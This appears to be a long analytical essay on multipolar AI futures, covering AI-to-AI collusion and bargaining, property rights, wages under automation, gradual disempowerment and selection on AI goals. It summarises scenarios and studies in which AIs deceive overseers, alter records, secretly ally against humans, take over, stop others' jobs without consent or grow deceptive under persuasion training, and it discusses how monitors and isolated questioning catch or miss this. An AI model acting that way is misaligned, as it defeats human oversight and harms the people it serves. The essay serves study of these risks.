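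Having more AIs does not raise the average share of power held by friendly ones. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of being friendly and all are equally strong, that average is a tenth whether there is one AI or many. A large population replaces a 10 percent chance of friendly AIs holding all power with a near certainty that they hold about a tenth of it. Whether this is better for humans depends on how much a small share is worth. If a friendly share *x* is worth √*x* to humanity, so that the first gains matter most, a certain tenth is worth about 0.32 and a 10 percent chance of everything is worth only 0.1. But if humans could survive only when friendly AIs held more than half of all power, a certain tenth would be worth nothing.

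| Number of AIs | Chance that at least one is aligned | Chance that most are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 0% |

The argument therefore works only if a friendly minority can protect people.

### Shared failures

These figures also depend on each AI's alignment being independent of the others'. But developers use similar methods, train on much of the same text and copy one another's successes. A flaw in a shared method could misalign every system built with it.

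Let *c* be the probability that all the AIs succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one friend among *n* AIs is then

0.1*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

With 20 AIs, this chance falls from 88 percent when *c* is 0 to 49 percent when *c* is 0.5 and 26 percent when *c* is 0.8.

Shared alignment methods are an advantage if they probably work. If 20 AIs each had an independent 90 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be 88 percent. If they all succeeded or failed together, that chance would be only 10 percent, although humanity would then face 20 misaligned AIs at once. *AI 2040* recommends publishing all AI research, which would spread a good alignment method to dozens of companies but could spread a bad one just as widely.

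*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario with commentary published by the group behind that plan, argues that the overall effect of having more leading companies is uncertain. More companies would produce a wider variety of AIs, according to the commentary, making it more likely both that some are aligned and that some are misaligned.

### What a friendly minority could achieve

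If the misaligned AIs united and attacked, a friendly tenth of the AIs would probably lose. In the economists' formula for conflict, a side with 10 percent of the resources wins 10 percent of the time when *m* = 1, and about 1 percent of the time when *m* = 2. Humans would then be no safer than with a single AI, and possibly less safe. But the misaligned AIs would have different goals and might not unite, or they might prefer a settlement to a fight.

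In the 2026 scenario, an aligned American AI called Elara-3 faces two misaligned ones, Agent-4 and Deep-2. The misaligned AIs have gained access to weapons in many countries but put their chance of taking over at 10 percent. They offer to leave Earth alone if Elara-3 lets them have most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Humanity survives but permanently loses three-quarters of what it might have had.

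Agent-4 and Deep-2 get more than their strength alone would justify because Elara-3 dislikes risk and cares about the people a war would kill. In the bargaining model of war, a side with a 90 percent chance of winning should accept a quarter of what is at stake only if it expects war to destroy at least 72 percent of what it values. An AI that cared greatly about human lives might well expect that. Its concern for people would protect them from a war but also weaken its bargaining position. Kokotajlo finds the scenario's sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but says similar things often happen in his group's role-playing exercises.

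The comparison with small states also has a weakness, because it holds only when a coalition needs its small members. Suppose any coalition with more than half of all power can win. If two AIs have 48 and 47 percent and humans have 5, humans can decide which AI wins, unless the two AIs join forces. If three AIs have 40, 35 and 20 percent, any two of them can win together, so the humans' 5 percent never makes a difference.

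Great powers can also preserve the balance between them at a small state's expense. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria did this by dividing Poland among themselves until nothing was left.

Humans would have the most to offer early on, while AIs still needed their data centers and armies. In the scenario, Agent-4 offers its services to dozens of governments, hoping to gain access to their computers and weapons. The United States responds by offering 15 percent of its AI computing capacity to countries that let American inspectors check for Agent-4. For a few weeks, the rivalry gives small countries a choice of powerful partners. After the AIs reach their settlement, Agent-4 and Deep-2 abandon the authoritarian governments that helped them, and these governments later fall.

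Wars among AIs could also kill people whom neither side meant to harm. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity might be a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict, and that if such conflicts were likely enough, gambling on a single AI could be safer. If war carried a 1 percent risk of human extinction each year, humanity's chance of survival would fall below 10 percent after about 230 years, or after about 45 years if the annual risk were 5 percent. Humans therefore need the AIs to stay at peace, but the agreements that keep the peace might exclude humans.

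### Deals that leave humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligences to be able to make agreements in ways that people can't. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on their book's website, they suggest that AIs might inspect one another's minds for dishonesty, or redesign themselves to make this easier. Two AIs could also supervise the construction of a third that both trusted to represent them, or merge into a single AI. Humans could not make such a deal, because they could not design a trustworthy mind or tell a fair proposal from a fraudulent one.

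*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes an ideal merger, in which the AIs read each other's code and adopt a joint goal that gives each as much control as it could have expected otherwise. If *U*₁ and *U*₂ measure how well an outcome satisfies each AI, one simple joint goal is to maximise

*wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂,

where *w* reflects their relative strength. Human wishes have no term of their own in this formula, so they count only as far as at least one of the AIs already cares about them.

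A real merger would probably be more difficult. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* points out that an explicit formula may not capture everything an AI values, and that an AI might deceive the others about what code it is running. Without reliable inspections, the AIs could face the same commitment problem that makes peace between humans and AI difficult.

In one ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, American and Chinese superintelligences with different goals secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both governments give AI more control over their armies and factories. In 2029 the AIs propose peace and design a joint successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both countries but instead serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

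The story is fiction, so it cannot show that such a deal is likely. But it describes a plausible danger, that rivalry between human governments could help AIs that had already stopped competing with each other. The later scenario turns out better for humans largely because one of the AIs at the negotiations is on their side.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that superintelligences might not need to communicate to ally against humans. If they all discovered the same best methods of reasoning, each could predict the others' choices by examining its own. This seems a weak basis for an alliance, because two AIs can reason in the same way and still have different information and goals.

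### Whether people could prevent collusion

Eric Drexler rejects the view that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. He thinks collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and can succeed even if some refuse to take part. Developers could instead use many systems with different training and roles, limit the communication between them and give them no memory of earlier tasks. Some systems would propose answers and others would look for faults in them, so a single honest critic could expose a deception.

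If each of ten critics had an independent 30 percent chance of reporting a deception, all ten would stay silent only about 3 percent of the time, but if they always behaved alike, that figure would be 70 percent. As with alignment, adding more systems helps much less if they tend to fail together.

The other ending of *AI 2027* shows how limits on communication might work. A company suspects its AI, Agent-4, of sabotage and cuts off the memory that half a million copies share. Researchers then question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but their lies about the details contradict one another, which helps to expose them.

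Yudkowsky and Soares consider it hopeless to rely on rivalry among AIs smart enough to matter. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares this to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children, who benefit as long as the sociopaths fight each other. The children pay informers from a treasure chest, but this works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. An AI that monitors others must be smart enough to notice their tricks but unable to betray its makers. If the AIs helped humans solve alignment, the misaligned ones would lose their chance of taking power, so their reason to collude would be strongest just before the work was finished.

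The 2026 scenario includes a similar failure. The American government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 is more intelligent, has altered its own records, and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human scientists cannot tell with confidence which to believe.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, and none of these replies refutes that. But his arrangements require people to control what each system knows and which other systems it can contact. They might let developers get reliable work from AIs they did not fully trust. They would give much less protection against superintelligences that already ran companies or armies and could contact one another freely.

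### Property rights as protection

Hanson thinks people should worry less about the values of future robots and more about the law they live under. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares life among far more capable robots to retirement in a foreign country, where retirees need the locals to respect property but not to share their values. Hanson expects humans to be safe if robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that AIs considering robbery would fear being the next victims, as Hanson had argued about uploads.

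This fear could protect even a very weak owner. Suppose 20 AIs each own 4.9 percent of all wealth and humans own the remaining 2 percent. If the AIs divided the humans' property equally, each would gain 0.1 percent of all wealth. But if taking that property raised an AI's risk of later losing everything to the other AIs by more than about 2 percentage points, it would expect to lose more than it gained.

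In their answer on the rule of law, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting that of humans. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief. Until fairly recently, people who respected property at home often did not respect the property of other cultures. If every AI saw humans as a separate category, robbing humans would set no precedent for robbing AIs. They also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice, and expect the human inhabitants to end up with almost all the power.

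AIs may also need law less than people do. The abstract of a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), argues that rules help humans cope with their limited ability to process information, favouritism and difficulty coordinating large groups. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts, which supports Hanson's view. But it also predicts that they will write, interpret and enforce laws, which might let them take human property legally.

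*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* starts from the view that AIs would take human property whenever the gain from using it better exceeded the cost of stealing it, though its author has moved some way towards Hanson's position. This calculation can leave out the danger of setting a precedent, which would be greatest if there were no clear line between human property and AI property. If AIs and humans owned shares in the same companies, or if some owners were uploads, cancelling human ownership would make other claims less secure. By contrast, a farmer can take eggs from hens without making the neighbours worry about their own property, because the line between people and hens is clear.

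### Experiments on groups of AI agents

Current AI systems provide some evidence about how groups of agents behave. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals fail to work together; conflict, in which agents with different goals harm one another; and collusion, in which agents cooperate when people do not want them to. Two studies from late 2026 provide evidence mainly about miscoordination and conflict.

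*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine. On one task, the agents built a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95 percent target meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

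Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, programs built by teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's capability therefore did not predict how much worse it would behave in a team.

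Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own parts of the program, so teams were less likely to test it as a whole, find that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, though they explained the news results less well. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to give the whole team a written safety specification.

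Rival superintelligences would not share a goal, so experiments on agents that serve different people are more relevant than experiments on agents that share one. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran 77 scenarios in which people's requests competed for a shared resource. In one group of scenarios, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, but Opus 5 agents never did.

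One person's needs could be overlooked even when no agent was hostile. In another group of scenarios, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user made a particular request, sometimes for medical reasons. A single coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. Agents often completed the order before reading a message about the request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that required Opus 5 agents to read their messages before completing an order. With the rule, 73 percent of the cases succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they were rerun unchanged.

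These results weaken the case that having many superintelligences would protect humans, because a friendly minority would have to act together, and agents that behave well alone may neglect a responsibility they share. Several of the best remedies gave one agent more authority or imposed common rules, so a group may have to become more like a single decision-maker to be safer.

The evidence on whether agents would collude is mixed. Agents that cannot share a budget would struggle to conspire, and Paliskara and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which agents with incompatible goals readily started a turf war. But the same paper also mentions a swarm of OpenAI agents that hijacked a public wiki in 2026, so groups of agents can already cause harm that nobody asked for.

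None of the agents in the two studies was a superintelligence or had much to gain by seizing power. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model. Many of the failures in the other study came from missed messages or inactivity, which more capable systems could probably avoid. The poor coordination of today's agents is therefore weak evidence that superintelligences could not collude. Diffusion of responsibility seems more likely to persist, since it also occurs in organisations full of capable people. A group of friendly superintelligences might be less prone to it, but people could not safely assume so from testing each one alone.

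## What humans would keep in a peaceful economy run by AI

Even without a war, people could lose most of their power through ordinary commerce. In rich countries, workers have historically received 60 to 80 percent of national income, and the owners of capital have received the rest. An AI that could do every job better and more cheaply would threaten the workers' share.

Working is only one of the roles people have in an economy. Suppose a donor pays a gardener to look after a park for the town's children. The gardener does the work, the donor decides what it is for, and the children benefit. If a robot replaces the gardener, the donor has as much control over the park as before. Humans could likewise become useless as workers and still matter as owners, voters or clients whose wishes AI carries out. The children are in a weaker position, because they benefit only as long as the donor cares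 about them.

In *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, Yang and Zhai (2025) expect most AI agents to remain proxies for human owners. They think agents that pursue their own survival would be too risky and have too little economic use to become common. If they are right, how power is divided depends mainly on who owns the AI.

### Comparative advantage and the price of land

A common reason for optimism about wages is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a person can write 1 report or cook 4 meals in an hour, while an AI with a robot body can write 100 reports or cook 40 meals. The AI gives up 2.5 reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a quarter of a report.

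Suppose a person can cook 4 meals or write one report in an hour, and an AI can cook 4 meals or write 10 reports in 6 minutes. If they trade at one report per meal, the person cooks for an hour and receives 4 reports instead of writing one. The AI spends the 6 minutes it would have needed for cooking on writing 10 reports, hands over 4 and keeps 6. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe the hope that even an AI to which people were like ants would trade with them for such gains.

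An hour of the person's cooking saves 6 minutes of the AI's time, so nobody will pay more for it than those 6 minutes cost. If the AI and its robot rent for $50 an hour, the cook can earn at most $5 an hour, and that limit drops to 50 cents if the rent falls to $5.

The cook's lower wage would buy as much as before if all prices fell at the same rate. Food prices may not, because food takes land and energy that AI can also use. Suppose it takes an acre to feed one person, and a company will pay $20,000 a year to cover that acre with solar panels for its data centers. The cook, who earns $10,000 for 2,000 hours of work at $5 an hour, cannot outbid the company. Trading with AI still leaves the cook better off than refusing to trade, but it does not guarantee enough to live on.

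### What happens to wages before and after full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages might change as machines take over more work. The paper divides work into small tasks of differing complexity and assumes that machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that keeps rising. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people, but it also pushes displaced workers into those tasks, which lowers wages. Investment in more machines can raise wages again by making workers scarcer relative to machines.

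If *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, in comparable units, workers stop being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches

*K* / (*K* + *L*).

When there is ten times as much capital as labour, this happens at about 91 percent. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages rise until machines can do slightly more than 80 percent of tasks and then fall by about 85 percent, even though about a tenth of tasks still require a human.

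They also simulate four scenarios in which capital can grow.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows about 2% a year and wages keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
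| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some hard ones remain | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the values that Korinek and Suh chose, wages collapse to about 36 percent of their starting level, not to zero. If automation is complete, wages stay there while output eventually grows by 18 percent a year.

The outlook for workers is worse if the model includes a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals. If a tenth of income goes to that resource, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and workers stop being scarce after 25 years. Society could slow this by reserving some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, but somebody would have to keep paying humans to do them.

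*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines where such an economy would end up, assuming that AI can do all work given enough computing power and that computing power grows without limit. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not have to. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while live performance may be supplementary.

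In his model, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. The number of people is limited, so leaving any one kind entirely to them, even one where they have a comparative advantage, would hold back everything else. People may keep some supplementary jobs to themselves, but only if their labor costs less than the computing power that could replace it.

If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

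*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from each unit. Total wages are *AH*, so they stop growing, and labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). When *Q* is 99 times *H*, workers receive 1 percent. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains would supply 10²⁸, so labour's share would eventually be close to zero.

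Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, which in his model means an economy without any computing power. If wages were lower, workers could do better by leaving to run that old economy among themselves. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's model, where the final wage equals what workers would earn if machines could do nothing. Workers today earn more than that because they have machines to work with, so both results allow wages to fall well below today's level.

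Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land, because workers who left would have to compete with AI for them. He argues that the total of wages and income from land would still rise. Workers who own no land could still end up poorer, because that total can rise while wages fall.

### Who would own the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that nearly all income will go to the owners of capital after full automation. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers to use it, so accumulating more of it raised wages and reduced its returns. If robots can do that work instead, accumulating capital would no longer have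 these effects.

Capital is already much less equally distributed than income. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1 percent hold 54 percent of the public stock that American households own, and the poorer half hold 1 percent. Many people's main asset is a house, which contributes nothing to making robots or chips.

Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, could reach a level such as 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

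Different savings rates would widen the gap further. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 20 percent a year on it. One reinvests 90 percent of its income and the other reinvests half. After 50 years, the first family is about 33 times as rich as the second, but the second is 117 times as rich as it was at the start. The second family could live extremely well and still lose most of its influence, because people often use wealth to outbid others for things like land or political support.

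Trammell and Patel recommend taxing capital progressively, especially large inheritances. Redistribution would be easier than today in one respect, since the economy would no longer depend on rewarding hard work. But capital would move abroad more easily. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. The investor would have twice as much there as in the other country after about eight years with returns of 5 percent a year, but in less than a year with returns of 100 percent. Land cannot move, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, so taxing them could not redistribute much for now.

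Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) separates Trammell and Patel's claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from their claim that only a global capital tax could then contain inequality. The second claim does not follow from the first alone, because wages could disappear without making incomes unequal if every citizen already had an equal, permanent stake in a fund that owned the robots. Restrepo mentions the similar option of treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns.

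A reader who helped develop the idea of gradual disempowerment objects that AIs will end up owning the capital, rather than the heirs of today's rich. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and AIs would know better than people which ones to buy. If humans began with all the capital and their share shrank by 2 percent each year, they would have about 13 percent of it after a century, even without any theft. The objection holds only if AIs can own property, or at least control it in practice. Trammell and Patel expect people to invest with the help of excellent AI advisers, but this protects people only if the advisers work in their interest.

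Humans could lose their property faster if it were seized outright. Rival AIs might hesitate to seize it because the precedent would threaten their own property, but a government with an obedient robot army would have less to fear from the people whose property it took.

### A model without trade between humans and superintelligence

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy in which humans and superintelligent agents do not trade. A fixed amount of money circulates among the agents. Each agent spends a fixed fraction of its money on its own products and the rest on those of others, and it chooses the split that brings it the most value per round in the long run.

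Suppose agent A gets value *a* from each dollar it spends on its own products and *b* from each dollar it spends on B's. If A spends a fraction *p* of its money on B's products and B spends a fraction *q* on A's, A eventually holds *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money. Its value per round is

[*q*/(*p* + *q*)] × [*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*].

Buying from B gets A better products but leaves it with less money. If B spends everything on A's products, A can either spend everything on B's and hold half the money, or buy almost nothing from B and hold nearly all of it. Buying is therefore worthwhile for A only if it gets at least twice as much value per dollar from B's products as from its own. Cai and colleagues show that the two agents trade in equilibrium only if this condition holds for both.

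In the following example, each agent starts with half the money and gets a value of 1 per dollar from its own products.

| Value per dollar from the other's products | Equilibrium | Value to each agent per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | No trade | 0.5 |
| 3 | No trade | 0.5 |
| 3 | Each spends half its money on the other's products | 1.0 |
| 3 | Each spends all its money on the other's products | 1.5 |

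In the first row, full trade would give each agent 0.9, but either could do better by buying less and accumulating money.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AIs and two humans. Every buyer gets more value per dollar from either AI than from either human. The AIs therefore never buy from humans, and money that humans spend on AI products never returns to them. Humans who kept buying would eventually run out of money, so in every equilibrium they trade only with each other or supply themselves, and the AIs add nothing to their welfare.

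This result depends heavily on fixing the value that each dollar buys, because humans then cannot win customers by lowering their prices. Comparative advantage works through prices: the AI in the earlier example buys meals because the cook charges less than the AI would lose by cooking. Only the long run matters in the model, so a human would refuse to buy a cure for a fatal disease if the money would not come back. The model also has no humans who own an AI or receive money from taxing one. Cai and colleagues leave different kinds of products, impatience and a growing money supply to future work.

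The model is weak evidence that trade would stop, but it illustrates a real difficulty. People with nothing to sell to AI can keep buying from it only if they own part of it or somebody gives them money.

### When states and companies no longer need people

Income from shares or from the state lasts only as long as something protects it. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people, and that AI could end this dependence. They called the result "gradual disempowerment".

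A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. It also needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI does their work and funds the state, those reasons for serving the public weaken together. After full automation, a strike would also threaten nobody. Restrepo notes that if half of all people stopped working, the economy would collapse today but would barely be affected then.

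Humans could lose influence without any AI planning it. A company might replace its managers with AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry might let AI make decisions because it is faster. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies the argument to culture as well, where AI would produce more of what people read and watch and might exploit their weaknesses. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another. For example, companies that no longer employ people could use their profits to lobby against taxes that support the unemployed.

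Constitutions may protect people who are not economically useful. Pensioners vote, and governments protect their incomes, although pensioners also have working relatives whom the state needs. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. AI soldiers and officials might defend it better than human ones if they were built to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. But whoever controlled their training could change what they obeyed, so people would need to secure protection against this while they still had the power to demand it.

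Trammell and Patel also suggest that people could keep some power because they could cause destruction, even if they were no longer needed for production. The reader who objected to their view of ownership replies that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines. Such a state would also have a reason to restrict or shrink a dangerous population. The ability to cause destruction therefore looks like a poor basis for lasting democracy.

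Aligned AI advisers could also help by telling people how a law or a merger would affect human influence in 20 years, and by helping them agree on a response. This would do more to reduce ignorance than to reduce competitive pressure. A company may still replace its managers with AI, even after learning that this will harm people in the long run, if holding back alone would bankrupt it. Governments might also keep the best advisers for themselves.

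If AI reliably obeys its owners, however, some humans stay in control. Most people could still lose their influence to a small group of owners and officials.

Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People also act on what they expect, as when customers withdraw their money from a bank because they think it will fail. Workers who expect AI to replace them may organise, vote or strike long before it does.

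This makes a smooth decline unlikely, but opposition works best while institutions still need people. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers as a group would keep their power even after wages collapse, because some essential tasks would still require humans. A general strike could stop production until machines learned to do the last of those tasks. In the aggressive scenario, that leaves about two years.

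## What long competition does to the values of the competitors

After AI had taken over the last essential human jobs, companies, states and AI systems would keep competing without human workers. Human goals could still do well if capable AI pursued them. But competition over many generations of AI might change which goals exist, because some goals help an agent spread and others slow it down.

### The selection argument

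*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes a trap that can arise in any competition. Somebody finds a way to gain an advantage by sacrificing something that everyone values. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others must copy them or disappear. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination limit these traps today, but Alexander expects technology to weaken all three.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies evolutionary theory to AI. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. None of these requires genes. AI companies build different models, base new ones on old ones or on a rival's methods, and drop those that sell badly.

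The Price equation, a general description of selection, shows what could change the population's goals. Let *z* be how much an agent cares about people and *w* the number of successors it leaves. From one generation to the next,

change in average *z* = [cov(*w*, *z*) + average of (*w* × Δ*z*)] / average *w*.

Average concern for people can fall in two ways. Agents that care about people may leave fewer successors, which makes the covariance negative. Successors may also care less than the agents they came from, a difference measured by Δ*z*, because of copying errors or deliberate redesign.

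Hendrycks expects obeying the law to be a handicap for AIs in competition. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that a law-abiding AI can, and it can also break the law when that gives it an advantage. An AI that is deeply involved in a company's daily work is also more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because of their effects, whatever the AI intends.

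Even a small handicap matters if competition lasts long enough. Suppose two kinds of agent start with equal resources. One puts everything into growth. The other spends a fraction *f* on things it values, which lowers its growth rate by the same fraction. After the first kind has doubled *n* times, the second kind's share of the total is

1 / (1 + 2^(*nf*)).

| Growth given up (*f*) | Share after 100 doublings | After 250 | After 1,000 |
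|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48% | 46% | 33% |
| 1% | 33% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Physical growth would end before a 1 percent difference in growth rate could eliminate an agent. Growing from one atom to 10⁸⁰, roughly the number in the observable universe, takes only about 266 doublings. If two agents started out equal and one grew 1 percent more slowly, it would still have about 14 percent of everything at that point. But selection can continue after total growth stops, because one agent can replace another. A type of agent that leaves 1 percent fewer successors per generation falls from half the population to about 0.004 percent in 1,000 generations. Hendrycks thinks millions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime.

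### Copying the winner's strategy

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that good values are a handicap. The assumption is that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each of which gains influence as effectively as the AI does. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans would keep 99 percent of the influence. The argument depends on humans having aligned AI as capable as the unaligned AI.

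If the assumption holds, the covariance in the Price equation is zero. An agent that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips would both grow as fast as possible, and they would behave differently only when they used what they had gained. The agent in the table that spends 1 percent on other things is spending too early.

Carl Shulman gave an example on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, in 2012. Two civilisations send out self-copying probes at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand at almost full speed by instructing their probes to create those lives later. Shulman guesses that carrying the instruction would slow a probe by about a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, which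 matters less than random differences in the distances between stars.

Even that delay would eventually decide the race if the universe were endless, but the race has to end because the expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Shulman also expects the probes' goals to change little, since computers can compare copies and correct errors far better than animals can. One reader commented that the plan requires great foresight and self-control. This would be a serious obstacle for people, but engineers could presumably build patience into a probe.

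### Goals that are a handicap

The Eudaimonians cannot copy everything the Locusts do without defeating their own purpose. Suppose burning an entire galaxy lets the next probes leave slightly sooner. The Locusts would burn every galaxy they reached, because they have no other use for them. The Eudaimonians could do the same for the first nine-tenths of the distance and then stop, but they would destroy most of the volume and keep only about 27 percent (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27).

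The Eudaimonians would also have to defend what they kept. Space may favour defenders, because attackers must carry everything across enormous distances. If it does not, the Eudaimonians would have to indefinitely match the resources the Locusts put into weapons, and there is nothing else the Locusts would rather use those resources for.

Moral constraints may help a competitor, even though refusing to lie or break treaties leaves it fewer options, because others may prefer to deal with an agent that cannot cheat them. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI that promises Alice a reward for her help. Alice refuses because the AI would do better to keep the reward once she has helped. If the AI visibly rewrites its goals so that it strongly dislikes breaking promises, she can trust it, and both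 gain.

This advantage depends on others being able to see the AI's goals, and it protects only those whose help the AI wants. Changing goals to gain an advantage could also go too far. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs on the edge of survival would each keep giving up a little more of their original goals to become better at bargaining and making threats, until they all had nearly the same goals. They might keep their promises to one another but retain almost nothing of what they originally wanted.

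An AI that cares about biological humans is at a disadvantage because they are fragile and a rival could threaten to kill them, even though keeping them alive would take few resources on the scale of the solar system. In the 2026 scenario described earlier, the aligned AI accepted a poor settlement partly because it did not want to put people at risk in a war. Uploading everyone would reduce this disadvantage, though many people might refuse.

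Passing on goals could also slow an agent's growth. Shulman's point about error correction applies to exact copies, not to new and better successors. An agent that cares what its successor wants has to check the design, while one that is content with any powerful successor can skip this step. If checking slowed an agent's growth by a tenth, its share would fall from half to 0.1 percent by the time a rival that skipped the check had doubled 100 times. The resources would then go to agents that were careless about goals, whatever their own goals were. Agents that expanded before working out what they wanted would have a similar advantage.

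Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* connects Alexander's essay with a paper by Batu El and James Zou, who trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and on simulated social media, a 7.5 percent rise in engagement came with about 189 percent more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The experiment is good evidence that competing for approval can reduce honesty, but the audiences were also language models and could not learn over the years whom to trust.

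These handicaps matter only if there are rivals without them. A rival that wanted paperclips would share them, since it would also lose by burning galaxies and have to check its successors. An AI that valued expansion for its own sake would be much harder to match. Nobody would have to design one, because selection could favour agents that cared a little more about growth in each generation.

### Races that everyone would prefer to avoid

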